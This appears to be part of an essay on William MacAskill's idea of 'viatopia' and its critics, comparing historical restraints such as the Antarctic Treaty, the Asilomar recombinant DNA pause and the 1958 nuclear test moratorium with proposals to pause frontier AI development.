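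Viatopia differs from utopianism, which aims directly at an ideal society, and from what Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which fixes the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks that when many huge problems arrive together, protopianism gives no guidance on questions such as whether to hurry towards cures for disease or slow down for safety. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People would also need the means and motivation to reflect, and stable institutions that no one could easily overturn.

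The formal definition is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge it today. This doesn't quite match the informal idea of a society on track for a near-best future, which *No Easy Eutopia* defines as one with at least 90% of the best feasible value. A society certain to reach exactly 50% of that value would meet the formal definition but have no chance of a near-best future.

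A very unlikely outcome can also move the benchmark. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and a society has an expected value of 50. Someone then discovers a one in 5,000 chance of an outcome worth 500. That outcome is now at the 99.99th percentile, so the benchmark rises to 500 and the society drops from 50% of the benchmark to about 10%, even though its prospects have slightly improved.

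Goldstein and Salib criticise the threshold itself. In their example, a society can choose between two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum. In the other, the society keeps its markets and democracy and is certain of 45%. If a failed coup is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of 10% (0.2 × 50%). But only the coup could reach the threshold, and Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy a supporter of viatopia should choose.

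| Prospects | Expected value | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Coup: 20% chance of 50%, otherwise nothing | 10% | No |
| The same coup, once it has succeeded | 50% | Yes |
| Markets and democracy: certain to reach 45% | 45% | No |
| Markets and democracy, with a 10% chance of improving to 100% | 50.5% | Yes |

The example refutes a policy of maximising the chance of crossing the threshold, but not the definition, which concerns a society's expected value and does not imply that anyone should gamble. A society that has chosen the coup but not yet carried it out has an expected value of only 10%, so it is much further from being a viatopia than its liberal alternative. The coup would have the higher expected value only if it were more than 90% likely to succeed. Goldstein and Salib also consider a liberal strategy that offers only 15%, which is still better than the coup's 10%.

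They also measure value against the physical maximum, whereas MacAskill uses the best feasible outcome, which may be lower. If the best feasible outcome were worth 80% of the physical maximum, the liberal society would reach 56% of the best feasible value and pass the 50% line. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone who thinks a good future must come about fairly can deny that a coup would ever lead to a near-best one. The example still shows that the 50% line adds nothing to a choice between strategies, because expected value already settles that choice.

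Other critics doubt that the concept helps much. In comments on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asks why people who have always been bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. On this view, viatopia would first need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. MacAskill partly answers Mathers in his February interview by committing to one contested feature, a wide distribution of power. He argues that any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and would hear too little disagreement to correct them.

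### Adapting markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib would rather improve institutions that already work than design a waystation. They call their view long-term liberalism, and they judge institutions by how much value they are likely to produce, without setting a threshold or deadline. They imagine a civilisation of many self-governing planets under a few shared rules, where higher levels of government cover more territory but impose fewer requirements.

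The institutions would still have to change. Markets can accommodate AI systems that act for particular people, since courts can punish the owner of a system that does harm. AI systems with goals of their own would need legal rights and duties, so that they had something to lose by breaking the law. Elections are more fragile than markets, because if every AI system had a vote and a new one cost $10 to make, someone could outvote a country of 100 million people for about a billion dollars.

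Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes and transfers to correct the inequality that efficient markets can leave. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Toby Ord warns that a good result might require enormous redistribution, which would then be the main reason the result was good.

Despite their dispute, MacAskill and the defenders of this approach both want dispersed power, open argument and limits on what any government can make permanent. They differ over whether ordinary politics can adapt in time. Democracies did build welfare states in response to industrialisation, but it took them generations. If a legislature needs ten years to decide how AI systems should vote, the question may already be settled before it acts.

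### Smaller commitments

More limited tools could help whichever side is right. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests letting a law expire either on a fixed date or after the world has done a certain amount of computing. Suppose a law lasts for as much computing as the world would do in 20 years at today's rate. If computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, the law would expire after about three years and three months. That would bring the review forward when events were moving quickly.

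Forethought also cites Intelsat as a temporary arrangement that worked. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, and it built the first global satellite communications network. Negotiations for a permanent version began in 1969, and it came into force in 1973. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join, and the permanent ones gave the United States a smaller share of the votes. However, the United States needed foreign partners because an international telephone link requires a ground station at each end, and a country with superintelligence might not need any partners.

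| Tool | What stays open | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The whole question, once the rule lapses | Whoever gained power in the meantime dictates the new terms |
| Scheduled review | The details, while the rule stays in force | Those who benefit from the rule block any change |
| Temporary ban on claiming resources | Who will own them | The country best able to take them leaves the agreement |
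| Agreement on outcomes to exclude | Everything not on the list | Somebody needs lasting power to enforce it |

A ban on claims in space could wait until it was needed, for instance when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The space economy would then need between six and seven doublings to overtake Earth's, if Earth's stayed the same size. At one doubling every six months, that would take a little over three years. Forethought also suggests adding a clause to other space laws now, under which nobody could claim anything outside the solar system without international agreement.

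Agreeing on what to exclude may be easier than agreeing on what to pursue. People who disagree about the ideal society might all reject an immortal sadistic dictator, or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A short list of prohibited outcomes would also lock in very little. Ruling out five of a hundred equally likely futures removes only about 0.07 of the 6.6 bits of uncertainty about which one will happen. But the list would need an enforcer, and a body strong enough to prevent every future dictatorship might become a dictatorship itself.

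### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty is the most successful freeze on territorial claims so far. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent by the 1940s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952, Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. In 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty, which came into force in June 1961.

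The Antarctic Treaty did not require any country to give up its territorial claim. While the treaty lasts, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing done in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent, but under the treaty the birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim.

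The freeze has held for 65 years. Each of the main members can inspect any other's bases at any time, and a base is hard to hide. The reward for cheating has also been small, since no mine there would have paid for itself. As interest in minerals grew during the 1980s, governments negotiated rules for mining, but Australia and France refused to sign them. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. They have found it harder to agree where there is money to be made. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves in the Southern Ocean, where fleets catch krill and toothfish.

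The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. Since 1991 any of its main members could have called a conference to review it, but none has. The mining ban has a similar review clause that takes effect in 2048, and it also stays in force unless members agree to change it. If the treaty had lapsed after 30 years unless everyone renewed it, a single government could have ended it by holding out for better terms. Scheduled review therefore seems safer than automatic expiry for a restraint meant to keep a choice open. Automatic expiry may be safer for a government or a constitution, because continuing it closes off the choice.

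### Pauses in science and weapons testing

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976.

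Scientists seem to have respected the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and everyone knew a conference was coming. Discipline was harder to keep once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it, and later destroyed the clones. The organisers at Asilomar had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the people present defined the problem.

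In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, the kind of extension MacAskill hopes for.

The nuclear powers had stronger reasons to cheat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The United States and Britain at first committed to one year, but all three countries continued the pause while they negotiated a treaty, even though France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. The next day it began a long series of tests that it had evidently prepared during the pause.

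| Restraint | Planned length | Actual length | Reward for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic claims | No end date | 65 years so far | Small |
| Recombinant DNA | Until a conference | 7 months | Scientific credit |
| Bird flu research | 60 days | 1 year | Scientific credit |
| Nuclear tests | 1 year | 2 years 10 months | Better weapons |

Two of the three pauses lasted longer than planned, which gives some support to the idea that a one-month pause could become longer. But these pauses are well known because people complied with them. When more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading companies carried on.

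### The incentives in AI

AI is much more like nuclear testing than like recombinant DNA research in 1974. Governments expect it to decide who is militarily dominant, and companies have staked enormous sums on it. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. That averages roughly $6 billion every six weeks. A pause in training would not waste all of that money, since the company could use the same machines to serve customers, but competitors would be catching up.

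Companies have begun to slow down a little. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to build successors. Such a law would create a short, repeated pause at nearly the point where MacAskill wants one, but it would not apply in China.

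Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would instead ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban would last much longer than any pause Amodei supports and would need even more cooperation from other countries.

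MacAskill suggests in a note that AI researchers could force the United States to hold the convention by refusing to work past the threshold otherwise. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies showed that they can organise by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not threaten to stop work, and they wrote that the world still lacks those tools.

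Claims on other star systems resemble the Antarctic case more closely. No company can yet earn anything from them, so a government that agreed to postpone them would give up almost nothing today. A large launch programme would also be hard to hide. Mining the Moon is already closer to being profitable, and several countries have passed laws to allow it. The Antarctic negotiators would probably have found it much harder to reach agreement if they had waited until somebody found a profitable mine.
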